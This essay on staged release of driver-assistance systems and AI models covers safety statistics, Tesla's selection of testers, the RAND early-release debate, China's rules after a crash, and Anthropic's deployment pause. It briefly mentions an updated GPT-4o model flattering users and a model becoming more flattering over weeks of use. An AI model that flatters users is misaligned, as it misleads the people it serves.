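Suppose the developer in the example installs new software after the third month and wants all nine cars to drive for a fourth. With the old software, the 13 clean car-months would have put the risk of a mishap in that month at no more than about 4%. If the developer is 90% sure that the update has not introduced a new dangerous fault, and in the worst case such a fault would cause a mishap at once, the chance of a clean month falls to 0.9 × 0.957, or 86%. The risk is then about 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. The developer would have to be about 94% sure of the update to keep all nine cars on the road. If the developer had no reason to trust the update, it would have to start again with one car.

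Bishop and colleagues say the old record remains usable if the developer can show convincingly that a change did not make the car less safe. This is hard with machine learning, and they think a series of repairs might just move the failure rate up and down.

Researchers have calculated how much an old record adds to confidence when the developer is fairly sure that a change did no harm. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car moves to a slightly easier setting, where 9% of situations are difficult instead of 14%. The assessor's confidence starts at 80%, rises to 84.4% after 200 failure-free situations in the new setting, and reaches 89.9% when 1,000 failure-free situations from the old setting are added. Further situations from the old setting would add less and less. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle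 Software* (2026) describes related methods as useful mainly when little data has been collected since a change.

A developer could avoid some of this trouble by releasing fewer, larger updates, but a dangerous fault needs a prompt fix. When releasing that fix, the developer can limit the new version to a smaller group until it has its own record.

### Choosing and teaching customers

A new group of users can weaken the inference as much as new software does. Bishop and colleagues require past use to resemble future use, and give the example that summer driving is a poor guide to winter driving. Similarly, how careful drivers use a car may be a poor guide to how everyone else will use it.

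In autumn 2021 Tesla chose testers for FSD Beta by scoring how owners drove. The score counted forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turns, following too closely, and being locked out of Autopilot for inattention. Tesla first admitted owners with a perfect score and then lowered the requirement. In November 2022 it opened the system to any North American owner who had paid for it.

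Choosing careful people for a risky test is sensible, but four of the five measures concerned driving by hand. Only the Autopilot lockouts gave any evidence of whether a person could supervise a machine. A score can also encourage bad habits. For example, an owner might drive through a yellow light to avoid a penalty for hard braking.

Tesla's finance chief said in October 2021 that customers using the score were 30% less likely to have a collision than those who were not. This is weak evidence that the score made anyone safer, because people who volunteer to have their driving graded are probably already more careful. To measure the effect, Tesla would have had to offer the score to a random half of applicants.

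Even if selecting testers reduces harm, it makes the results look better than they will be once ordinary owners join. Suppose the car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and selected owners miss 1 in 100 of these errors while ordinary owners miss 1 in 20. Over a million miles, selected owners would miss ten errors and ordinary owners would miss 50. A developer that used the first group's record to decide how many ordinary owners to admit next would expect only a fifth as many missed errors per mile as would occur.

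The developer could correct for this by also admitting a small random sample of ordinary applicants and monitoring them more closely. It could publish results separately for owners with high and low scores. If owners with lower scores have many more collisions, the developer should slow down before it admits the rest.

Since 2026, Dutch owners have had to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can use Tesla's system. This excludes hardly anyone, so it biases the data less than a driver score does. A quiz can also correct false beliefs, such as the idea that the car drives itself, which was common among Autopilot users in the IIHS survey.

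The quiz is much less likely to keep people attentive, since longer training didn't do so for the drivers in the Model 3 study or for Uber's operator. Someone who passes it may be looking at a phone two months later, and Tesla's monthly reports to the RDW will help detect this only if they include drivers' attentiveness.

### The argument over early release

Every stage takes time, and delay can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled what would happen if the United States waited for nearly perfect automated cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

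| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars in the first scenario improve quickly because so many people use them, and they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most.

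OpenAI makes a similar argument for *iterative deployment*, its term for releasing a series of gradually more capable models. It argues that learning from real use is essential to safety because no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. Bing's long conversations are an example of something Microsoft had not foreseen and learned about from users. OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt to each step.

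The RAND result depends heavily on the cars being safer than human drivers from the start. Kalra herself asked how anyone would know that they were. By the method of her earlier study with Paddock, it would take over 40 billion miles of driving to show that cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. A developer that believes it meets the condition for early release therefore cannot show this from deaths alone.

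The direct effect of the first cars is also small. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars drove 1% of all miles, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year if they were 10% safer than people, or add about 37 if they were 10% more dangerous. Almost all of the 1.1 million lives depend on later improvement and widespread use. Owners' miles may speed up that improvement, but the scenarios compare a start in 2020 with one in 2040, so they provide little reason to skip a six-month stage of testing.

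Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of any outcome. She thought automated vehicles should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly safer than the average human driver and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says this did not influence the work.

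Critics of early release object that bystanders never agreed to take part, and that customers pay to take on a risk the developer should bear. In medicine, a researcher needs each participant's informed consent. The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that this rule does not work for technologies released into society. Nobody can identify every pedestrian who might meet a test car. Even if someone could, the rule would give each pedestrian a veto, however great the benefit to everyone else. And the risks of a new technology are often unknown, so nobody has the information people would need to consent.

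Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions instead. Several amount to a staged release, in which the developer first exhausts other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then enlarges the experiment deliberately, monitors it, and can stop it. Approval by a democratically legitimate body replaces individual consent. Because a majority could still sacrifice a few people for its own convenience, other conditions require protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, a right to withdraw, and compensation for irreversible harm.

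Owners of driver-assistance systems easily meet some of these conditions because they can read the warnings, switch the system off and enjoy the convenience, while a cyclist on the same road can't. Defenders of early release can fairly reply that cyclists never consented to learner drivers either, but learners must follow rules made by public authorities, often have an instructor in the car, and are covered by insurance if someone gets hurt. By the same standard, a public authority should examine a driver-assistance system before customers test it, and the developer should compensate anyone the system injures.

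The complaint that customers pay to be testers is weaker on its own, since they also get a usable product. It becomes serious when the developer also leaves them legally responsible for faults they could not have known about. Van de Poel's framework requires a clear division of responsibilities, but a user agreement that assigns nearly all of them to the driver is unfair even though it is clear.

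The need to learn from users justifies exposing them to a new model only as much as that learning requires. A few thousand volunteers using the updated GPT-4o daily for several weeks might have revealed its flattery before OpenAI released it to everyone.

### China and the United States

China restricted customer testing after a fatal crash. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on. It warned of an obstacle, and the driver took over only seconds before the impact.

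In April the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of the car industry. It told carmakers to stop public beta tests of driver assistance, to test updates thoroughly and get approval before sending them to customers' cars, and to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft binding national standard, planned to take effect in 2027, for systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision.

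Requiring tests and approval before an update shifts the search for faults towards trained testers, who can check how a car handles a badly marked barrier at night without putting a family at risk. The ban on beta tests is harder to assess. Xiaomi's system was already on sale, so such a ban would not by itself have prevented the crash. The first customers to receive an approved update also still find out how it behaves on roads where nobody tested it. If carmakers respond to the ban by sending each update to every customer at once, they will lose the small group that might have revealed a fault early. An authority could avoid this by approving a staged release, limiting the number of cars at each stage and requiring carmakers to report before adding more.

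The United States has no such step for supervised systems, whose owners count as ordinary drivers. A manufacturer does not need NHTSA's approval to send an update to a million cars overnight. So American owners have produced billions of miles of evidence that European and Chinese authorities lack. They and the people around them were also the first to encounter the faults, including failures to warn drivers in sun glare, which NHTSA is still investigating.

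### Anthropic's pause

AI developers usually decide for themselves when to move a model to the next stage. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of its most advanced new models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company did this because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and it has already delayed some launches.

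Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

While the pause lasts, Anthropic depends more on trained testers. It has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued, so even the employee stage was smaller than usual.

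Because of the pause, Anthropic will miss evidence about what the public would do with the new models, including how often criminals would try to misuse them. It will also learn less about failures that develop over weeks of ordinary use, such as a model becoming more flattering.

Anthropic can get some of the lost evidence in other ways. A classifier can wrongly block harmless requests, such as a network administrator's question about scanning the company's own servers. Anthropic can count these mistakes by running the new classifier on conversations with its existing models, without blocking anyone. People may ask a stronger model for different things, so the count would be approximate.

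A general release would reveal less about missed attacks than one might expect, because the classifier that misses them is also the developer's main way of detecting them. If criminals made 1,000 serious attempts a week and the classifier missed 5% of them, 50 would get through every week, and the company might hear of them only from the victims. Improving the classifier before release, so that it missed 1%, would reduce the number to 10.

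How much harm the pause prevents depends partly on other companies, because a criminal who cannot use Anthropic's newest model may be able to use a rival's that is nearly as good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices spread because customers and recruits come to expect them from other companies. He also rejects stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". To address competition, he proposes legislation that would bind every developer, including requirements for testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Without such legislation, Anthropic will have to decide how long to hold back a model while its competitors collect evidence and revenue from theirs.
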